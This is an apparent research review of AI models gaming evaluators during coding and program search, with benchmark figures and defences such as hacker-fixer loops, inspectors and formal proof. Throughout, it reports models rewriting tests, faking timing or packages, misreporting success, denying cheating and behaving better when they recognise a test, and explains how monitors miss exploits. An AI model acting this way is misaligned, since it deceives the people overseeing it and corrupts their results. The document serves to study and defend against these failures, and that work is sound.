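Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from tasks in LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. They had a language model change the tests to contradict the task description, so that no honest solution could pass. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, if a function should double its input, a test might require 5 for an input of 2. The other version includes both the correct test and the wrong one, so the same input has to give both 4 and 5.

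In the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues instructed the model not to change the tests, and to stop and report any that were flawed. A model that followed these instructions would pass none of the tasks, so every pass is an exploit, and no one has to judge the code to detect it. To ensure this, they removed any SWE-bench task where the developers' own fix or the unchanged program still passed the altered tests.

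The study tested eight models, the newest of which was GPT-5, and let each submit up to ten attempts per task. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 49%. But GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong answer. SWE-bench tasks involve whole projects instead of single functions, and the models also had more tools for them, so the difference is hard to attribute to one cause.

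The exploits fell into four classes: changing the tests, making comparisons succeed regardless of the answer, giving different answers to repeated calls, and recognising particular tests. Changing the tests made up more than 79% of the exploits by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used all four classes, and each class made up more than 14% of their exploits. Protecting the test files would therefore stop most exploits by some models and far fewer by others.

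Models also exploited the tests more often when they could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed. Their exploit rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%, while their average pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%. Program searches often return test results to the model too, so they may involve the same trade-off.

These rates describe what a model does when it is stuck, not how often it exploits an ordinary evaluator. They are most relevant to searches on open problems, where nobody knows whether a better solution exists.

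### When the instructions forbid it

METR tried several changes to o3's instructions, and none helped much. Later studies found that changing instructions had larger effects. The table's ImpossibleBench figures are for LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests.

| Test | Model | Loose or neutral instructions | Strictest instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| ImpossibleBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
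| Anthropic's impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Anthropic's impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Anthropic's impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Anthropic's impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Cybersecurity tasks | average of 22 models | 33.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-5's drop from 92% to 1% is less impressive than it looks, because the loosest instructions were impossible to follow. They required the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which conflicted, so a model that favoured the tests was not clearly disobeying. The strictest instructions removed the conflict by telling the model to stop if the tests were wrong. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

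Letting the model end a task by asking for human help worked better there. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, this option cut GPT-5's exploitation rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A program search usually lacks this option, since it prompts the model for another candidate even when the task is hopeless.

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's April 2026 system card (safety report) for Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes. On the computer-use tasks, the prohibition raised the rate for Claude Opus 4.6.

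The cybersecurity figures come from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode. Each of the 22 models tried 23 tasks once under each of three prompts, and the researchers audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under this prompt, eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, and the remaining exploits shifted from looking up solutions online towards probing the test system. Kouremetis reports that prohibitions increased cheating in four models, but each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so a single extra case raises its rate by more than four percentage points.

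### Do stronger models do it more?

Results from 2025 were mixed. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally exploited the evaluator more often, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 did so less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in exploitation rates over time across all developers, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

The behaviour of OpenAI's models got worse and then improved. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the flagged rate at only about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees, though its title describes a much worse result under test. GPT-6 Astra then received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6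 Sol in a simulation that OpenAI based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, although those flags cover more than exploiting evaluators.

The newest independent comparison is a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test runs agents repeatedly through each of 25 scenarios. The reward-hacking rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan defines reward hacking broadly and counts, for example, an agent that freed up storage by deleting a file another team was still using.

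Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, also improved on its predecessor. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark of tasks that contain tempting shortcuts. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the next-lowest rate. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate was 34%, compared with 57% for Fable 5.1. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily take more shortcuts, since METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified.

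A stronger model may exploit evaluators more often because it is better at finding and writing exploits, or less often because it can solve more tasks honestly. Suppose two models each use an exploit on half of the tasks they can't solve honestly. If one can solve 60% of a benchmark, it uses exploits on 20% of the tasks. If the other can solve 90%, it uses them on 5%. For this reason, Gabor and colleagues warn that exploits may have moved to harder tasks instead of disappearing. Thaman's results fit this explanation, because models with rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. Falling rates on an old benchmark are therefore weak evidence about how often models will use exploits when searching for a solution to an unsolved problem.

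Training matters at least as much. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman found exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, with a gap in all four kinds of task. The two training processes also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a high rate either. OpenAI's reasoning models also rely on it, and GPT-6.2 Astra has one of the lowest rates so far. Developers now look for exploits during training and try to remove them, which probably explains part of the recent decline.

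### What the rates leave out

A measured rate depends heavily on what researchers count as reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues excluded partial solutions that included guesswork. One of these solved small inputs properly but always returned 0 for large ones, which could be a cynical attempt to pass the tests or an honest best effort. Counting such solutions would raise Claude Code's rate on the fair problems from 2% to about 23%. Most of them failed the visible tests, so the higher figure would overstate the danger to a search that keeps only programs that pass.

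Automatic labels also contain errors. Thaman checked 50 runs that the benchmark had flagged and 50 that it had not, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. Fixed rules can still miss a new kind of exploit.

Language models used as monitors can miss far more exploits. When Zhong and colleagues gave monitors runs that were certain to contain an exploit, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor misses half of all exploits and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% means a true rate of 20%. UK AISI, which also uses a monitor, describes its rates as lower bounds.

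Audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, have found widely varying rates of cheating. Kouremetis cites a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of run logs and another study that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. In Dreadnode's own study, with neutral instructions, cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes, or about 15% of all runs. The studies used different models and conditions, so better detection may explain only part of the gap.

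Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged several Fable 5.2 runs, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded legitimate, but the numbers in those descriptions turned out to differ from those in the code.

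Many studies choose tasks because a model can exploit them, which makes exploit rates look higher than they would be in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2%. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to update, then said it had updated the tests. The 2% figure covers false reports as well as exploits, so it is not directly comparable with a benchmark's exploit rate, but it is closer to what a programmer might encounter day to day.

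A newer problem is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. When peralice added a sentence to one prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's exploit rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited an ordinary benchmark task that was not designed as a trap, and peralice suspects that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. The work took a few days, and the prompt comparison covers only one environment.

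According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's own audits also found signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The figure for earlier models was 32% to 36%. Anthropic gives little indication, cheema notes, of how Mythos 5.2 would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test. If models recognise tests more often, part of the decline in measured exploitation rates may not carry over to real work.

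### Selecting programs and training models

In systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the evaluator selects programs but does not change the language model, so once the developers repair the evaluator, they can start again with an empty database and the same model.

Even a low exploit rate matters over a long run, as with CacheCraft's missing slice. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in Gray Swan's tests was 0.8%, and at that rate 500 independent candidates have a 98% chance of including at least one exploit. The rate for a particular search could be much higher or lower, since it depends on the evaluator and how much of it the model can see. If the evaluator has no gap the model can exploit, the rate is zero whatever the model tries.

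In reinforcement learning, developers use the evaluator's scores to adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. A successful exploit therefore makes similar exploits more likely, including on other tasks.

In a simplified form of training, developers keep only the attempts that pass and train the model to reproduce them. If the model solves a task honestly on 10% of attempts, exploits the evaluator on 1% and fails on the rest, exploits make up one in eleven of the passing attempts. If it learns to copy those attempts perfectly, its exploit rate rises from 1% to about 9% in a single round. The increase is larger on tasks the model is worse at. If it succeeds honestly on only 0.1% of attempts and still exploits the evaluator on 1%, exploits make up ten in eleven of the passing attempts, and its exploit rate rises to about 91%.

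Learning to exploit evaluators can also affect how models behave outside programming. Thaman cites several studies in which models that learned to do this also became more deceptive or did harm in other settings. Some systems, such as *ThetaEvolve*, can use an evaluator to train their language model by reinforcement learning while they search for better programs. If the evaluator has a gap, repairing it and emptying the database may not be enough, because the model may already have learned the exploit.

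## How can an evaluator be made harder to exploit?

A specification gap does the least damage if developers find it before the search starts, because no exploit has spread yet. But developers discover some gaps only when a program exploits them, so they also need checks during the search and on the winning program.

### Rejecting or penalising invalid programs

*Quantify the optimization target*, part of Google Cloud's documentation for AlphaEvolve, advises developers to make correctness a condition for getting a score rather than one part of the score. It calls this the "primary defense" against programs that game the evaluator. The developer writes an output contract, and the evaluator checks that a program meets it before measuring anything else. CacheCraft's contract, for example, requires a program to return exactly the budgeted number of tokens.

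Separating accuracy from the metrics being optimized matters most when there are several, because AlphaEvolve keeps the best program for each metric and chooses parents from among those programs. If accuracy were just another metric, a program that instantly returned nothing could remain the fastest and keep being chosen as a parent.

A softer option is to let programs break a rule and deduct a penalty:

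score = quality − *w* × violation

Suppose breaking a rule raises quality by 10 points and incurs 3 penalty units. With a penalty weight *w* of 2, the program loses 6 points but still gains 4, so the search favours breaking the rule. With a weight of 4, it loses 12 points and is 2 points worse off. The break-even weight is 10/3, or about 3.3.

A penalty weight that deters one violation may not deter another. If a smaller violation gains 2 points and incurs only 0.1 penalty units, it still raises the total score at any weight below 20. If the possible gain has no limit, as when a program can fake its running time to report any speed-up, no fixed weight is high enough. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends a much higher weight when a search ignores a constraint. If that fails, it suggests stating in the problem description that solutions breaking the rule are invalid whatever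 they score. Rejecting these solutions in the evaluator is more reliable, because the problem description isn't used in scoring.

If an evaluator rejects invalid programs, the search learns nothing from those that were almost right. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend giving invalid programs low scores instead. They tested a related idea by adding a step to OpenEvolve that returned failed programs to the language model for repair. On the transaction problem, repairing a program with a syntax error improved the final score by a factor of 1.1. On a problem about reordering database tables, a program that had exceeded its 600-second limit ran in 2.6 seconds after repair and became the best of the run. These are single cases, and they are more direct evidence for showing failures to the model than for giving them scores.

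One page of Google's guidance calls for a strict condition, but another, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, recommends gradual penalties even for hard constraints and a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests.

Keeping the scores of invalid and valid programs in separate ranges lets a search build on near misses without ranking them above valid programs. Suppose an invalid program scores the share of tests it passes, which is always below 1, and a valid program scores 1 plus a non-negative measure of its quality. A program that passes four of five tests then gets 0.8, and even the slowest valid program gets at least 1. The developer still has to exclude invalid programs from the final result, in case the search finds no valid ones.

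### Attacking the evaluator before the search

Before starting a long search, a developer can try to fool the evaluator. Weimer's questions about programs that are empty, crash or run forever are a quick way to start, and the developer can use a language model to look for less obvious exploits.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, did this on a large scale, using 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the task descriptions, but not the evaluator's code, and told them to pass without solving the task. At least one of the models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A language model decided which passing runs were exploits, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 affected tasks. The true share of exploitable tasks is probably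 higher, because these three models may have missed some exploits.

One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display software, or by replacing the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the expected answer. Blocking one of these exploits did not stop the other two from working.

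The researchers' hacker-fixer loop therefore automates repeated repair. In each round, a hacker agent, which can read the evaluator's code, tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer agent changes the evaluator to block the exploit. A solver agent then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in one round, or after ten rounds. Tasks that share evaluation code also share repairs.

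Gemini 3 Flash played both the hacker and the fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired evaluators without seeing their code. Some attacks came with a hint describing a publicly known exploit. KernelBench tasks require fast GPU kernels and all use the same evaluator. The experiments also used 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which covers a wide range of command-line jobs.

| Share that pass | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
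|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a hint | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without a hint | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

On KernelBench, the evaluator that came out of the loop rejected every honest program as well as every attack. To save computing, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution as the solver, and it never called the standard function for loading custom GPU code. The loop therefore didn't detect that the fixer had blocked this function along with the exploits. After an extra repair step, in which the fixer was shown honest programs that had failed, the evaluator passed 98% of honest programs and still rejected every attack. An attack counted as successful only if it reported at least a twelvefold speed-up, so the 0% attack success rate doesn't rule out smaller false gains.

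The hacker devised much more inventive attacks when it had access to the evaluator's code. KernelBench calculates speed-up by dividing the reference program's running time by the candidate's. One hacker left its own kernel unchanged and made the reference program do pointless calculations, which gave a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attackers without access to the code found this attack. When the researchers ran the loop with no access to the code and no shared repairs, the hacker found no new attacks after two rounds. However, 52% of the hinted attacks still worked on the resulting evaluator, so a failed attack is weak evidence that an evaluator is sound.

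Terminal Bench tasks have less evaluation code in common, and the repairs worked less well there. Given three attempts per task and no hints, the attacker still beat 30% of the repaired evaluators. The repaired evaluators also rejected honest solutions more often. On a task to debug a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This blocked programs that faked a successful run, but rejected solutions that changed the calculation for good reasons.

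The repairs can still be worthwhile. If one attempt in ten is an unhinted attack, they reduce the share of exploits among passing attempts from 5.4% to 2.8%, but they also reject one in seven honest attempts that would otherwise pass. Some gaps cannot be repaired. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents, but inside the test environment the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion.

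A less demanding precaution is to have a second model read the setup. Google DeepMind's web interface for AlphaEvolve includes a critique agent, whose prompt lists exploits that the developers have seen. The interface also has a test stage, which runs the starting program through the evaluator before the user commits to days of computing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who used the interface for more than 2,300 experiments over three months. The agent was good at spotting familiar exploits, but new ones still commonly appeared once the searches were running. One participant said that in many cases when a search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". The study doesn't include counts of the exploits the agent caught or missed.

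### Keeping candidates away from the scoring code

The evaluator's own code needs protection once the search is running. Google Cloud recommends comparing everything outside the editable region with the original and rejecting any candidate that changed it. This check would have stopped CacheCraft's edit at iteration 1264.

It also recommends rejecting candidates that use certain Python features, such as `os`, `eval` and `setattr`, which can reach files, run hidden code or alter other parts of a program. Any such list is incomplete. The attack on KernelBench's reference program used `gc`, a module that can find objects anywhere in the program's memory. A simpler attack replaces the clock function in the `time` module with one that always returns zero. Neither module is on Google's list, and CacheCraft's missing slice involved no suspicious feature.

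Running the candidate in a separate process is a stronger defence, because the candidate then can't replace the evaluator's clock or slow down the reference program. The KernelBench fixers added such a separation, but the later repair step removed part of it because it broke some legitimate programs that managed the GPU directly.

Google Cloud also advises developers to put the scoring logic in a file that the language model can't see. Secrecy makes exploits harder to find, but models beat all 323 exploitable tasks in the audit without seeing the evaluator's code. Preventing candidates from changing that code matters more. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model improves the software around an agent, lets the model read validation scores and even expected answers. But the model can write only to its own working area, and the scoring code runs outside that area.

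### How much freedom should the search have?

A smaller editable region leaves fewer ways to cheat, but it may also exclude the best solution. Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* gives the extreme example of restricting AlphaEvolve to linear regressions with a single parameter, which leaves so little to explore that an ordinary search through the possible settings would be enough. The position of the region also matters. The search can switch to a different type of model if the region covers the whole routine that builds a predictive model, but not if it covers only the step that prepares the data.

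Cheng and colleagues found that full rewrites made exploits more frequent and subtler, but they still recommend switching to full rewrites when small edits give the search too little variety. Before switching, the developer should remove any code from the file that the search doesn't need to change.

Ishibashi and colleagues' tests of Vesper on circle packing suggest how much more freedom to edit code can improve results. Each Vesper agent can read, edit and run its own copy of a whole project. With GPT-5.2-Codex, Vesper scored 2.636, while OpenEvolve scored 2.541 with the same model and number of tokens. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freer edits, since Vesper's agents could also test and debug their programs before submitting them.

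Part of this trade-off disappears if the evaluator runs separately from the candidate program, with its own copy of the data and limits. The model can then rewrite the whole candidate without changing how it is scored. A search with more freedom can still be less efficient, because it has more ways to waste its budget.

### Repeated runs and alarms

Google Cloud suggests running each program twice on the same input and checking that the outputs match. This catches programs that score well by chance. It would also reject a legitimate algorithm that makes random choices, unless the evaluator fixes the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values. The check does not catch exploits that produce the same output every time.

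The same guidance recommends fixed seeds for the evaluator, so that all candidates face the same test. The repaired KernelBench evaluator instead uses unpredictable seeds, so that a program can't prepare for particular inputs. A reasonable compromise is to use the same seeds for all candidates during the search, which makes their scores comparable, and then test the best ones with new seeds that no candidate could have seen.

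Some measurements vary from run to run whatever the developer does. Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring each candidate several times and using the median, which a single lucky run can't raise much.

Suspicious results can also be signs of an exploit. According to Google Cloud, a program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer. A sudden late jump in the score is also suspicious, because scores in AlphaEvolve experiments usually rise quickly at first and then level off. A real discovery can cause a jump too, so a jump should prompt a review rather than automatic rejection. Checking for suspicious results is most reliable where mathematicians have proved a limit, as with the 26 circles, because any score beyond it must be false. Such checks miss exploits that bring only a modest gain.

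### Using a second model to inspect candidates

A language model can look for exploits that no fixed rule anticipates. In Vesper, a second agent reads each scored candidate and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged programs can't become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues ran the system with and without this check, each time with a budget of 40 million tokens. They also varied the model that wrote the programs and whether it could look up earlier attempts. The table gives the best valid score from two runs.

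| Model | Can look up earlier attempts | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 2.63599 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 2.63586 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 2.63598 | 2.61232 |

The check never improved the result, partly because of its cost. In the first row, a budget worth about $391 paid for 452 candidates without the check but only 338 with it. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the inspector flagged 8% of candidates in the first row and 17% in the second. It flagged none from the smaller model, so the tokens used to check that model's candidates were wasted. Each row had only two runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

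The comparison also makes the runs without a check look better than they should, because the researchers could discard impossibly high scores afterwards. On an unfamiliar problem, nobody would know which scores were impossible, so an inspector would be more useful. Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how many exploits the inspector missed or how many honest programs it flagged.

Inspecting a program before running it can save computing. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes training a model for machine-learning tasks. Early versions of the model often shuffled the sample answer file and submitted it. The developers had OpenAI's o3-mini read each program first, and any program it flagged received a score of −0.5 without being run.

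An evaluator that reads code can be misled by the code's comments. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from ACES, a system that aims to fill an archive with programming puzzles for every combination of ten skills. One language model writes the puzzles, and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. In one experiment, the first model began adding false comments saying that simple code required unrelated skills, such as tree traversal or string handling. The second model copied these claims into its labels, so the archive seemed to be filling with varied puzzles. The researchers solved the problem by removing the comments before the second model saw the code.

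*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a problem similar to the one in *ACES*: models acting as judges give too much credit for descriptive comments, clean structure and conventional names, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs.

In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), two damaged models wrote Python that could not be parsed in about two thirds of their answers, nearly always because of a misplaced closing bracket. A judge model, Qwen-2.5-72B, read the answers without running them and approved 61% of the unparseable ones from one of the models. When that model had 128 attempts at each of 421 problems, the judge approved at least one answer for 96% of the problems. Removing the approvals of unparseable answers lowered this figure to 67%. None of the 70,239 unparseable answers from the three models in the study passed the tests.

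Python's parser can reject answers that aren't valid Python almost instantly, so it makes sense to run the fixed checks first and show a model only the programs that pass. Letting the model veto candidates is also safer than letting it score them, because a search for higher scores can exploit the model's mistakes. Google Cloud advises against using a language model's rating as the live score because it is slow, noisy and easy to exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a search for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely. The search used a second model's estimate of the danger as its score, and ended up collecting prompts that led the second model to rate harmless answers as unsafe. A judge that compared two answers proved harder to fool than one that rated a single answer.

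### Checking the winner

After the search, the developer can run checks that would be too slow to run on every candidate. When Oved and colleagues audited their transaction schedules, they went through the 200 programs from each run in order and reran only those whose score would beat the best valid one so far, about six per run. They point out that these reruns would have been unnecessary if the evaluator had recorded how much of the job each candidate completed.

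A second calculation helps only if it is independent of the first, as the false prices in the Cloudcast problem showed. The developer should base it on the task's original data and reuse as little of the evaluator's code as possible.

Held-out tests catch programs that work only on the inputs used in the search. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes searches for better agent software, with secure code as one of the goals. One version scored 100% on the 30 search tasks, up from 46.7% for the original software, but it did so by reward hacking. Another search method repeatedly produced versions that hard-coded the pattern of crashes in the search tasks. The researchers therefore judge security on tasks outside the search.

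A held-out test loses its value with repeated use. If a developer tries 50 winning programs on it and keeps the best, the test has become part of the search, and the top score will again include some luck. A held-out test also shares any fault in the evaluator's rules, so a fresh set of 300 transactions would not expose an evaluator that accepts schedules that omit most of the transactions.

The final check is to look at the program and its output. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* rarely worked through programs of more than 1,000 lines, and looked mostly at the objects the programs had constructed and at pictures of them. This can be quicker than reading code and needs no programming skill. For example, the fault would be hard to miss in a drawing of the polygon whose corners AlphaEvolve had bunched together.

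### Finding out what the goal is

All these checks depend on the developer knowing what to check for, and the mathematicians often did not know at first. They ran a short search, saw what went wrong, changed the evaluator and started again, sometimes many times before a run of several days. One participant said that users discover step by step "how you actually specify the objective".

One participant wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few flat cuts as possible. The score rewarded only complete solutions, so it gave the search no measure of progress toward one. The participant suggested partial scores, but warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The AlphaEvolve team proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while the score still favored complete ones. The participant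 had known from the start that a solution must cut every edge, but had not needed to decide how to score one that missed a few.

Many users have the resources for short trial searches. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends starting with about 100 programs, and pausing to revise the problem description or the penalties if no clear trend has appeared after about 1,550. But the study's participants had no strict limits on computing, and the study had no comparison group. It is good evidence of how experts come to understand their own goals, but not of how many exploits this prevents.

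People who can't write down a goal can often still say which of two solutions they prefer. Google Cloud suggests building the score from such choices. An expert sees pairs of outputs and picks the better one in each. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the weights that best explain the choices. If *d* is the difference between two solutions' weighted scores, the model predicts that the expert will pick the higher-scoring one with probability

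1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

Cheng and colleagues propose something similar because they had trouble weighing an even workload against running time when distributing a model's experts among GPUs. Suppose a human expert's choices imply a weight of 0.4 for each percentage point of balance and −0.1 for each millisecond. A program that is 5 points better balanced but 10 milliseconds slower then scores 5 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.1 = 1 higher, which gives a predicted 73% chance that the human expert will prefer it. The evaluator can use the fitted weights as a fixed formula and score programs without a person or language model. Cheng and colleagues also suggest using inverse reinforcement learning to infer the score from examples of good solutions.

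Neither Google Cloud nor Cheng and colleagues report a test of these ideas in a program search. A learned score can reflect only differences seen by the expert who compared the programs. If every program in the comparisons kept all the GPU experts available, the choices contain no information about a program that drops 97% of them, and the formula would reward that program for its excellent balance. The evaluator would need a separate rule to reject such programs.

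## Does formal proof close the gap?

A test checks a program on the inputs someone chose, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Such proofs have too many steps to check by hand, so people use a program called a proof checker. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, and its library, mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on.

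A proof checker such as Lean can serve as an evaluator. Each candidate is a program with a proof that it meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. The checker rejects the candidate if any step of the proof doesn't follow. A proof that passes guarantees only that the program meets the specification the developer wrote.

### The largest number in a list

Suppose a developer wants a program that returns the largest number in a list of 64-bit integers, and writes this specification for the result *r*:

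*r* ≥ *x* for every *x* in the list

A program that ignores the list and always returns 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest signed 64-bit integer, meets this specification for every list. Lean would accept a proof of this, and the proof would be correct. An ordinary test with the list 3, 8, 5 and the expected answer 8 would have rejected the program, so a proof that a program meets a weak specification can guarantee less than one good test.

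Adding a second condition, that *r* is in the list, repairs the specification, because only one answer can satisfy both conditions. If *r* and *r*′ both did, each would be at least as large as the other, so they would be equal.

The usual program reads the list from left to right and stores the largest number so far. To prove it correct, the developer shows that the stored number meets both conditions for the part of the list already read. This is true after the first number, and it stays true after each further number because the program replaces the stored number whenever it reads a larger one. It is therefore true at the end of a list of any length.

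The argument needs a first number, which an empty list doesn't have. No program can meet the second condition for an empty list, because nothing can be in it. The developer has to decide what the program should do instead, such as return 0 or report an error. Restricting the specification to non-empty lists makes the proof possible, but it also lets the program do anything when the list is empty.

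The specification also leaves out running time. A program that compares every number with every other one meets the specification, but it needs about a trillion comparisons for a list of a million numbers, where the usual program needs a million. A developer can state and prove a limit on the number of steps, but the time in seconds depends on the machine, so a search for fast programs still has to run and time them.

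### From a search result to a theorem

Georgiev and colleagues combined program search with formal proof on the finite-field Kakeya problem. Points have whole-number coordinates that wrap around at a prime number *p*, whereas in the cap set problem they wrap around at 3. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to find the smallest such set. With *p* = 5 and three dimensions, there are 125 points and 31 directions, and each line has five points.

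AlphaEvolve first searched for programs that could build a Kakeya set for any prime. The evaluator ran each program on many large primes and scored it by the average size of its sets, relative to the number of points available. A good score was evidence, but not proof, that the program would also work for primes the evaluator had not tried.

The researchers then gave a promising program to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning. It produced a proof that the construction works, and a formula for the size of the sets. One construction in three dimensions has

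*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier result had the same first two terms but left a remainder that could grow in proportion to *p*. The researchers compared such formulas with the sizes they had already computed for several primes. A match made them more confident in the proof, but the proof could still have contained a mistake.

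In one case, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, then translated Deep Think's argument into a formal proof. The proof covered the infinitely many primes that no evaluator could have tried.

This worked in three dimensions because the proofs were long but elementary. They mostly counted points in overlapping sets, and mathlib already contained every fact the proofs needed. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, a kind of equation whose number of solutions varies irregularly from one prime to the next. The size of the sets therefore had only an approximate formula, with an error that grows like *p*^1.5, so the researchers had no exact values to compare with their computed sizes. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof. The researchers checked it by hand, and did the same in five dimensions.

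### How far machine-checked mathematics has come

Those experiments date from 2025, and a gap in mathlib is much less of an obstacle now. People spent about 20 years of work on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and that proof has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic's models wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

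A larger project followed in October, on the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math reports that dozens of AI agents under its direction wrote a complete Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The project exposed many small errors in the published arguments and had to resolve 34 discrepancies that were more serious.

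AI systems also write formal proofs of new results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version in Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation method is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast program can do it in general.

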